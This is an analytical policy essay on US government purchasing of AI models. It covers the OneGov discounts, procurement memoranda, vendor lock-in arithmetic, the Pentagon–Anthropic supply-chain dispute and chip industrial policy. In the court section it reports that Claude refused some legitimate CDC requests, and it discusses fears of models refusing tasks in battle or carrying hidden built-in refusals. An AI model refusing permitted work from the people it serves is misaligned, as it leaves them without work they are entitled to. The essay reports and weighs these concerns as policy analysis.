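In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's was an "other transaction" agreement for prototypes, and the Pentagon had committed just under $2 million to it when it was announced.

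In December it launched GenAI.mil, a website intended to give more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to AI models. At first it offered only Google's Gemini, though officials said the other three companies' models would soon follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026. Both had by then been approved for use with sensitive but unclassified information. Claude was never added, because the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits the company wanted on military use.

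More than fourteen months passed between OpenAI's agreement and ChatGPT becoming generally available on the military's main AI website. The agreement covered prototypes and wasn't a contract for that website, so this is only a rough measure of delay. Officials have not said how much of the time went on security approval, engineering or negotiation. But signing an agreement quickly did not get the product to most staff any sooner than this.

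In May 2026 the department also signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. That would be about seven months after it told staff to stop using the company's products, which is fast for the Pentagon but would be a long wait if a supplier failed during a war.

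### Models for a dollar

The GSA's programme for government-wide deals, OneGov, gave staff access much more quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

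The GSA estimates that its AI deals have saved $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees covered. Agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have paid full price for all of them, which seems unlikely. These employees also have access to the tools but may not all use them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* credited ChatGPT alone with 3.5 million federal users, but the GSA's 3.5 million covers the AI deals together. OpenAI itself claims more than 1 million government users.

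The GSA official in charge of technology products said that the companies' one-dollar prices would "eventually increase". OpenAI's second agreement began on 1 October 2026 and lasts 27 months. It gives agencies half off the normal price of tokens, with no minimum order and no platform fee, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*. State, local and tribal governments can use it too. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported that OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user.

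Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, to 31 October. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user, while other reports describe the $1 offers as per agency. Anthropic then moved to a 40% discount on tokens. Google's offer was due to end on 15 November, and in late October the GSA had not yet said what would replace it.

The discounts are large, but agencies no longer know what they will pay. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that suppliers do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. An agency that chose a model in 2025 because it cost a dollar must now find the money for it in a budget it started planning before the offer existed.

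The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), for example, gave Claude to all its workers in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). Eleven days before the dollar offer ended, news came out that HHS planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition. HHS later said the contract would be a six-month "bridge" to keep the service running while it arranged a longer one.

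Two procurement lawyers interviewed for FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* doubted HHS's justification for the award. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University said the argument was circular because only Anthropic can supply Claude, and HHS had described the functions of a general chatbot without explaining why it needed Claude for them. She also asked why HHS hadn't prepared for an end date that everyone knew. David Timm, who handles contract disputes, pointed out that HHS had managed without Claude earlier in the year, after President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government and before a judge blocked the ban. He thought a rival supplier would have grounds for a protest.

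HHS has a reasonable practical concern, because taking a tool away from an entire department disrupts its work. But the department had more than a year to plan for a competition, and a cheap trial has now given one company an advantage it didn't have to compete for. A small firm that can't afford to give its product away for a year may never get the same chance.

### The current American rules

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memoranda M-25-21, on how agencies should use AI, and M-25-22, on how they should buy it. The first requires extra safeguards for high-impact uses, including tests before deployment, an assessment of likely effects, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. The second tells agencies to seek clear prices and the right to move their data to another supplier. It also bars suppliers from training publicly available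 models on the government's non-public data without explicit consent. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out the president's order against what he calls "woke AI" and applies to large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and must not slant their answers towards an ideology. Agencies have to put these requirements in new solicitations and, where practicable, add them to an existing contract before extending it. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* explains that agencies should treat the requirements as conditions of payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

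*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon turned requirements for truthful and neutral AI into standard contract language in October 2026. A company has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Buyers can test truthfulness, at least on questions with settled answers, but neutrality is much harder to judge, and a supplier can't know in advance which answers an official will find slanted. Buyers may adapt the language to each purchase, which avoids pointless paperwork for simple tools but could lead two offices to treat the same model differently.

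NSPM-11 gave the armed forces and intelligence agencies 120 days to speed up purchases of advanced models from several suppliers, to close the gap with what the public can use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's broad principles to become contract requirements, including the demand that suppliers be unable to switch a system off.

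The memorandum sets a deadline for the review but no limit on how long a new model may take to reach staff. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. If the department published how many days each model actually took, Congress could see whether the delay was getting shorter.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets a public body design its own competition. For example, it could invite ten companies to apply, test the models of the best four on real tasks and negotiate with two. After choosing a winner, it must normally wait eight working days before signing. If a losing company sues in that time, this usually stops the contract automatically. Britain has no equivalent of the GAO's 100-day limit. A lawsuit also costs more than a GAO protest, which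 discourages weak complaints and probably some good ones.

Britain also makes heavy use of frameworks. Its G-Cloud catalogue lets public bodies order cloud services from approved suppliers without running a full competition each time. In 2020 the government set up a *dynamic purchasing system* for AI, a list that suppliers can join at any time, which avoids the main weakness of a closed framework. In 2025 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these were plans to cooperate, not purchases.

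EU law sets minimum periods for national governments. Companies usually get at least 30 days to answer an open invitation sent electronically, and the buyer must then wait at least 10 days between announcing its choice and signing. The whole procedure takes much longer, and the European Court of Auditors found that its average length rose from about 63 days in 2011 to 96 days in 2021. Over the same period, the share of procedures with only one bidder rose from 23.5% to 41.8%. These figures cover all kinds of purchases, not just AI, but they are a reason not to assume that a slower process attracts more competition.

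A government that can use an open-weight model may avoid some of the delay. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, several Chinese local governments were running it in their offices. They did not have to negotiate a licence, but they still needed computers, engineers and some assurance that the model's answers were correct.

### How much do governments buy?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has collected public records of AI spending from 2013 to 2024.

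| | United States | Europe, including Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, 2013–24 | $3.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Other transaction agreements, 2013–24 | $0.65 billion | Not applicable |
| Grants, 2013–24 | $15.9 billion | Not counted |
| Purchases in 2024 alone | $0.81 billion | About $1.25 billion |
| What the figures measure | Money that agencies committed | Value at award, often the maximum |

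Stanford HAI presents its European and American procurement figures separately because they measure different things. European buyers often use frameworks and record the most they might spend over several years, while the American figures add up the money agencies formally committed after AI first appeared in an award. Europe's figure overtook the American one in 2024, but this doesn't show that Europe spent more. The European figures are more useful for comparing countries within Europe. Britain accounts for $1.6 billion of the European total, well ahead of Germany with $505 million and France with $320 million.

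The fast routes were still unusual in the American data. Agencies signed 185 "other transaction" agreements for AI, compared with 3,347 ordinary contracts. The agreements made up about 5% of purchases but 14% of the money, and the median agreement was worth nearly $1 million, compared with $150,000 for the median contract. The Defense Department accounted for 74% of the money spent through both routes in 2024.

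All these figures stop before the deals of 2025. Even if extended, they would miss most of what happened next, because a one-dollar order adds almost nothing to total spending, even if it gives AI to a whole department. Public databases also leave out secret contracts. Spending on AI is therefore a poor guide to how much a government uses AI or depends on it.

### Does faster buying weaken safeguards?

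The steps in a government purchase exist because officials have wasted public money, favoured friends or bought insecure products in the past. Critics of faster buying worry that officials will repeat these mistakes. The HHS contract is a reason to take the worry about competition seriously.

However, the long process of buying and approving software does not reliably provide the safeguards that matter most for AI. In 2025, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information, even though these systems were already affecting decisions about people. Agencies had until April 2026 to put all the required practices in place, so the next lists will be a fairer test.

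If agencies can't document the checks on the AI systems they already have, buying more systems sooner will probably add to the backlog. But much of the delay comes from steps that don't help officials judge whether a model works, such as forecasting its price a year and a half ahead or repeating a security review that another agency has finished. Agencies could cut those steps and spend some of the time they save testing models on their own cases.

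Agencies could also refuse to switch on a high-impact system until the risk information is complete, and withhold payment if the supplier doesn't provide its share of that information. M-26-04 already links payment to truthfulness and neutrality, so agencies know how to write such a contract. They would need to test the system again after each major update and get information from the supplier about problems that appear later. In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would have the Pentagon create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

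## Who controls an AI system once a government depends on it?

Before a government buys an AI model, it can make several suppliers compete for the contract. After the purchase, its staff connect the model to their records, write instructions that suit it, test it on their own cases and learn where it goes wrong. If the supplier then raises the price, alters the model, restricts its use or withdraws it, the government must either accept this or do much of that work again. Dependence that is costly or slow to leave is usually called *vendor lock-in*.

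Governments have dealt with supplier lock-in for decades, for instance with fighter aircraft and payroll software. Lock-in can be worse with AI because the supplier often keeps running the product. After a dispute with a manufacturer, an air force can keep flying its aircraft until it runs short of spare parts, whereas an agency that uses a model over the internet could lose access overnight.

### A worked example of leverage

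Suppose an AI model would do work worth $40 million a year to an agency, and three suppliers each offer one for $10 million a year. Before the agency buys, no supplier can charge much more than that, because the agency would choose one of the others.

The agency chooses one and builds its work around it. Moving to another supplier would now cost $30 million for new software connections, tests, security approval and training. If the agency expects to use the replacement for three years, that comes to $10 million a year. The current supplier can therefore charge almost $20 million a year before it pays the agency to leave:

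highest yearly price = rival's yearly price + (switching cost ÷ years of use)

The price also can't exceed the $40 million that the work is worth, since above that the agency would rather do without.

| Situation | Rival's yearly price | Switching cost | Highest yearly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| After it, with two usable rivals | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
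| After it, with one usable rival, which raises its own price | $15 million | $30 million | $25 million |
| After it, with no usable rival | – | – | $40 million |
| After it, with a second supplier kept ready | $10 million | $6 million | $12 million |

An agency can switch to a rival supplier only if the rival can do the job, has security authorisation and accepts the agency's terms. Keeping a second supplier ready might cost $3 million a year. The agency would waste this money if the first supplier behaved well anyway, but having an alternative would cut the extra amount the first supplier could demand from $10 million a year to $2 million.

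The same arithmetic applies to restrictions. Suppose a supplier forbids a use worth $8 million a year to an agency. The agency will complain but stay if switching costs $10 million a year, and leave if it costs $2 million. The government's leverage depends on how much the supplier would lose if the agency left. A company with billions in other sales can do without a $10 million customer, so the government needs another way to press it to lift the restriction.

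### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The fullest public account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts she described.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company later offered them a special version under looser terms than commercial customers get. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. With these two limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

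That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's AI website. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include similar language.

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control. It argues that a company that can forbid a lawful operation has taken over part of the job of the president, whom voters elected to command the armed forces, when nobody elected the head of Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also worried about delay. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, which an officer facing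 incoming missiles would have no time to do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that such a supplier creates uncertainty in operations.

Anthropic's case is partly technical. The company said its tests showed that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and a developer should know better than its customers how its model fails. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Officials can gather scattered facts about people's purchases, travel and friends, and could use a model to combine them into a detailed profile of every citizen, possibly without breaking any law. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

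Anthropic's position is strongest when the customer can easily leave, because the company is then only declining to sell something. As the customer grows more dependent, the refusal becomes more like a veto. But Anthropic's limits were in the terms from the start, before the Pentagon came to rely on Claude, and it was the Pentagon that wanted new terms. The limits were also only contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

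On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

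Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its products. He gave agencies that needed time to replace them, like the Pentagon, six months. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

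The Pentagon had little leverage as a customer because its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. The government put far more revenue at risk by threatening the company's other business. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times the agreement's maximum annual value.

### Two courts, two answers

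Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court. Judge Lin decided one case on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided the other by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
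| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Necessary, and absent | Unnecessary |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedural steps the Pentagon skipped | Made the designation unlawful | Made no difference to the outcome |
| Result | Designation and wider bans blocked | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

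Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. The appeals judges distinguished Lin's reasoning from their own without rejecting it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the Supply Chain Security Act required malicious intent too.

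The courts also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals judges accepted this as a reason to fear that Claude might refuse requests during a battle, when lives could depend on its response. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

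The government first claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the Pentagon installed it. It later abandoned that claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Training can indeed make a model refuse a task without anyone intervening after installation. But this is a weak reason to single out one company, because every supplier trains its models and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that agencies could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder them.

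On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), though three cases are limited evidence. The request was still pending in late November.

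For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and order contractors to remove it from their work for the department. Those contractors can still use Claude for unrelated business, and civilian agencies can still buy it. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, so he may have meant the standard terms under which ordinary contractors buy Claude.

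### The June memorandum's clauses on suppliers

The White House gave its answer to the dispute in NSPM-11, its June memorandum, which has four provisions that bear on control over suppliers.

The demand is that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's approval. A company's promise not to use an off switch would not really satisfy this demand, because the company would still be able to use it.

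Whether agencies can meet this standard depends on where the model runs. A supplier can always turn off a model that runs on its own computers. It can't reach a copy that the government runs on its own isolated computers, and technicians can confirm that nobody has changed that copy by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the copies of Claude it had supplied to the Pentagon. With respect to Anthropic, the Pentagon therefore already had most of what the clause demands, but the clause covers any commercial entity, including a cloud company that runs the computers.

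A fingerprint can't show whether the model had an unwanted refusal built in from the start. Testers can find common refusals by giving the model thousands of realistic military tasks, but they could easily miss a rare or deliberately hidden one. Each new version poses the same problem, though the government can keep using the old one until it has finished testing.

The clause binds officials, not companies, so it has legal force against a supplier only after an agency writes it into a contract. Even then, a court may take months to hear a case about a system that failed during an operation, so a copy of the system that the supplier can't access protects soldiers better than a right to compensation does.

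Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. This requirement is easy to enforce because federal agencies can normally end a contract "for convenience", without proving that the supplier did anything wrong, if they pay for the work already done. If they end it "for default", the supplier may have to pay for the failure, but the agency needs evidence that the supplier failed.

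The memorandum does not define "pattern" or set a minimum number of incidents. The policies also ban ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, so in principle an agency would have to drop a company that repeatedly helped it spy on Americans illegally. An official who had ordered the spying would be unlikely to enforce that requirement. The Constitution also limits the government's freedom to end a contract as punishment for criticism, whatever official reason it gives.

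An agency head may waive a company's exclusion for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The text has no provision on renewing waivers. A year is enough time to switch to a supplier that already has security authorisation, but probably not enough to complete a new purchase from the beginning. The reports don't go to Congress or the public, so outsiders may not learn how often agencies keep using excluded companies.

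**Several vendors.** The memorandum's call for several suppliers amounts to keeping a second supplier ready, as in the worked example. The Pentagon has signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, but an agreement alone doesn't make another company's model ready to use. Two models may respond differently to the same instructions, so staff have to test both on real work and practise switching. Having several vendors also won't help if they all impose the same restriction or depend on the same cloud company.

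### What ending a contract costs the state

The Pentagon's departure from Anthropic shows how dependent it had become on the company. Although it had just declared Anthropic a threat, in March it gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products and required Anthropic to keep providing Claude in the meantime. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

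Civilian agencies moved faster, which disrupted work at some of them. Several cut off access within days of Trump's order, before arranging a replacement. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. Trade associations told the court that contractors were having to re-engineer products that had Claude built in. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

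Excluding a company also strengthens the ones that remain. If an agency has three usable suppliers and bans one, the other two know they have less competition. But they have also seen that a company can be banned for refusing a contract term. Some will accept terms they would otherwise have refused, and others may decide that military work isn't worth the risk to the rest of their business.

A leading laboratory may also have something the state can't get elsewhere. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos. The government thus wanted help with its most sensitive computer defences from a company it was removing from its supply chain. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses NSPM-11 for the Council on Foreign Relations. In it, Michael Horowitz, a former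 Pentagon official, questions how the country benefits if it loses the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

### Could the state avoid depending on a supplier's consent?

A government can run an open-weight model on its own computers. No company can then withdraw the model, and the government's engineers can retrain it to remove unwanted refusals. NSPM-11 allows agencies to adapt such models or build their own. However, the government would have to accept a somewhat less capable model, hire engineers whom most agencies lack, and manage without a supplier to help when the model failed. These drawbacks are often acceptable for routine work such as summarising documents, but less so for cyber defence, where an attacker may be using the newest model available.

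Keeping a copy of a commercial model in a government facility gives the government access to better technology for a limited time. The contract would have to let the government keep using the copy after it stopped working with the supplier, perhaps for two years. The copy would slowly fall behind newer models, but the government could change suppliers without interrupting its work, which would remove much of the old supplier's leverage. The supplier would want a higher price for this right and would reasonably worry about theft, because every additional copy is another target for spies.

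The state could also use compulsory powers such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. The act works well for goods such as steel or ventilators, which companies already make and are usually glad to sell, but it is much less clear that it would have worked against Anthropic. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms. The government could have replied that the limits were a formality and that it wanted the same model. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide between these arguments.

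If the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude for autonomous weapons, compelling the company would have been even harder. A court can order a company to hand over a file, but it can't make unwilling researchers work carefully, and the best of them could resign and find another job within days. Compulsory powers are therefore more useful for keeping an existing system running in an emergency than for getting a new one built.

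Public ownership would give the state the most formal control, because it could set the terms of use and forbid the laboratory to withdraw a model. The American government has one version of this arrangement with its nuclear weapons laboratories, where it owns the sites and hires contractors to run them. But buying a frontier laboratory would be extremely expensive. Anthropic went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. A president also probably couldn't act alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

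A cheaper version is a *golden share*, which lets the state veto certain decisions without buying the company. The United States obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. With a golden share in an AI laboratory, the government could block a foreign sale or the sudden withdrawal of a military model. Stakes that governments buy mainly as investments are part of industrial policy and do not necessarily bring such powers.

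Public ownership would do little to address AI as a rival in its own right. A publicly owned model could still behave in ways its developers didn't intend, and the officials responsible for finding such problems might hesitate to report a flaw in a system that their own government had spent billions on and wanted to use. Ownership would also remove a check on the state, because no outside company would be left to refuse dangerous or abusive requests from officials.

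### Who decides the permitted uses?

Even a government with a perfectly reliable copy of a model would need rules for how to use it. The courts in the Anthropic case ruled on how the Pentagon may treat a supplier, not on whether the armed forces should use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance.

The firm that makes a model knows it best and can refuse to sell it for a use it thinks unsafe. But the firm may change its limits if its leadership changes or it needs money, and other companies may accept the work it refuses. Once the armed forces depend on a firm, its judgement about how the model should be used can become public policy without a vote.

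**The executive** is elected and can act quickly, but "all lawful uses" lets it set many of its own limits. American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite, and NSPM-11 ordered an update. Officials often interpret surveillance law in secret. NSPM-11 promises to respect constitutional rights and privacy laws, which EPIC dismisses as "lip service".

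Courts can stop illegal conduct, but only after someone brings a case, and victims of secret surveillance may never learn that they have a case to bring. Judges are also reluctant to interfere with the armed forces during a war. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, weighing the needs of a military in combat against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

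**Congress** can write rules that bind both the company and the president. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official and the other contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, thinks the authority should rest with Congress. He wants the next defence and intelligence bills to include the revised weapons rules, the ban on unlawful surveillance and money for independent testing. Horowitz also wants Congress involved, but he points to growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress writes.

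Other governments divide this authority differently. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, so a Chinese laboratory would find it very hard to refuse openly as Anthropic did. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, which leaves the decision to each member state.

Surveillance is probably easier for Congress to legislate on. It could forbid agencies to use AI to build profiles of Americans from bulk data without a warrant, and a supplier worried about such profiling could then accept "all lawful uses" more comfortably. Autonomous weapons are harder, because a fixed ban might soon be out of date and might not cover a missile defence system that has to react in seconds. Congress could instead require the Pentagon to show in independent tests that a weapon meets a set reliability standard, and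 to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

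## What industrial strategies are the United States and China following?

Good contract terms and a second supplier do little for a government if nobody can make the chips, build the data centres or generate the electricity that AI needs. *Industrial policy* is deliberate government action to change which industries a country has, through subsidy, purchase, ownership, regulation or trade controls. Private companies pay for nearly all of the growth in AI in the United States, and the government mostly removes obstacles for them. The Chinese state pays for a much larger share and sets targets that its officials must meet.

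The American strategy is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, a list of more than 90 measures on innovation, infrastructure and relations with other countries. President Trump signed three executive orders with it, on data centres, AI exports and the neutrality of the models that agencies buy. The plan came with no new money, so agencies have to pay for it from their ordinary budgets. It also lacks the force of law, as Felt and Pan (2026) point out in *Governance of AI*, and the next president could drop it on taking office.

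In March 2026, China's parliament approved a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. In its proposals for the plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies. The State Council's August 2025 plan to spread AI, "AI Plus", adds targets for AI use. These documents aren't budgets, but ministries, provinces and state banks write their own plans to match them.

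### Chips: from grants to shares

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised nearly $53 billion for chip-related activities, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). About $39 billion of this was for factories. Companies that build chip factories also get a tax credit, which Congress raised in July 2025 from 25% to 35% of what they invest. Any company that qualifies gets the credit, so officials don't have to choose between applicants. Under the 2025 law, construction must begin by the end of 2026.

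In August 2025 the Trump administration took a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each (Fortune, 2026). Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that the Biden administration had awarded but not yet paid, so Intel gave up shares for money it had already been promised. The rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces.

The Intel stake gives the US government very little control. The government has no board seat or special information rights, and it must vote with the board on most matters (OPB, *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company*, 2025). Evertiq (2025) reported that the deal also removed the government's rights to share in profits and reclaim money under the earlier grants. Those grants had tied public money to what Intel built, whereas the value of the shares depends on what investors think of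 the company.

One term of the government's deal with Intel directly serves industrial policy. If Intel's ownership of its factory business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. In October 2026 the government's shares were worth roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. That works out at about $95 a share. Selling the factories would let the government buy shares at about a fifth of that price, at the expense of Intel's other owners, which gives those owners a strong reason to keep the factories.

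The government has made more than $30 billion on paper from its Intel stake, but it can't spend the gain unless it sells. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion before the share price fell sharply. A high share price also doesn't show that Intel makes more advanced chips in America.

By October the administration had announced 43 deals for shares, or for rights to buy them later, worth around $30 billion. By Mint's count, 14 were in semiconductors, at least 16 in metals, minerals and other natural resources, and nine in quantum computing, including $1 billion for IBM. The minerals deals are partly a response to China, which restricted exports of rare earths twice in 2025. In July the Commerce Department planned to require shares from seven companies in return for federal money to develop technology (Nitzberg, 2026, *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies*). Four more deals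 in October were worth a total of $389 million. Two of the four companies, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, are trying to build fusion power plants.

The legal basis for these deals is uncertain. The Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* objects that the CHIPS Act doesn't expressly let the Commerce Department take shares in the companies it funds. Cato favours free markets and opposes the policy regardless of its legality, but a court could also question whether the Act allows it. Management is another problem. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the deals for the Council on Foreign Relations, told Mint that Washington has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. According to Fortune, the Council keeps the most complete public account of what the government owns.

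China's government has been buying shares in chip companies for longer than the US government has. Its main vehicle, usually called the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. The finance ministry and large state banks supply much of the money, and the fund invests in companies that design chips, make them or build chipmaking equipment. In 2025 the state added a 60 billion yuan AI fund and a venture fund that starts with 100 billion yuan from the central government and is meant to reach 1 trillion in total. These figures overlap because the Big Fund's 2024 phase invested in the AI fund.

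Beijing also guarantees its chipmakers customers. According to press reports in late 2025, officials told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete. The policy gives Huawei and its smaller rivals income while their products are still worse than Nvidia's, but it makes Chinese computing less efficient during that time.

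China can't quickly catch up in chip quality through spending alone. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and produces more faulty chips.

### Export controls

In export controls the American government has its most direct power over the industry, because a company that sells a restricted chip without a licence breaks the law. Controls on AI chips for China began in October 2022. The Commerce Department measures a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

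1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Until January 2026, officials refused by default to license sales of such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now provides for case-by-case review if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips do not. The seller must show that the sale won't delay chips for American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

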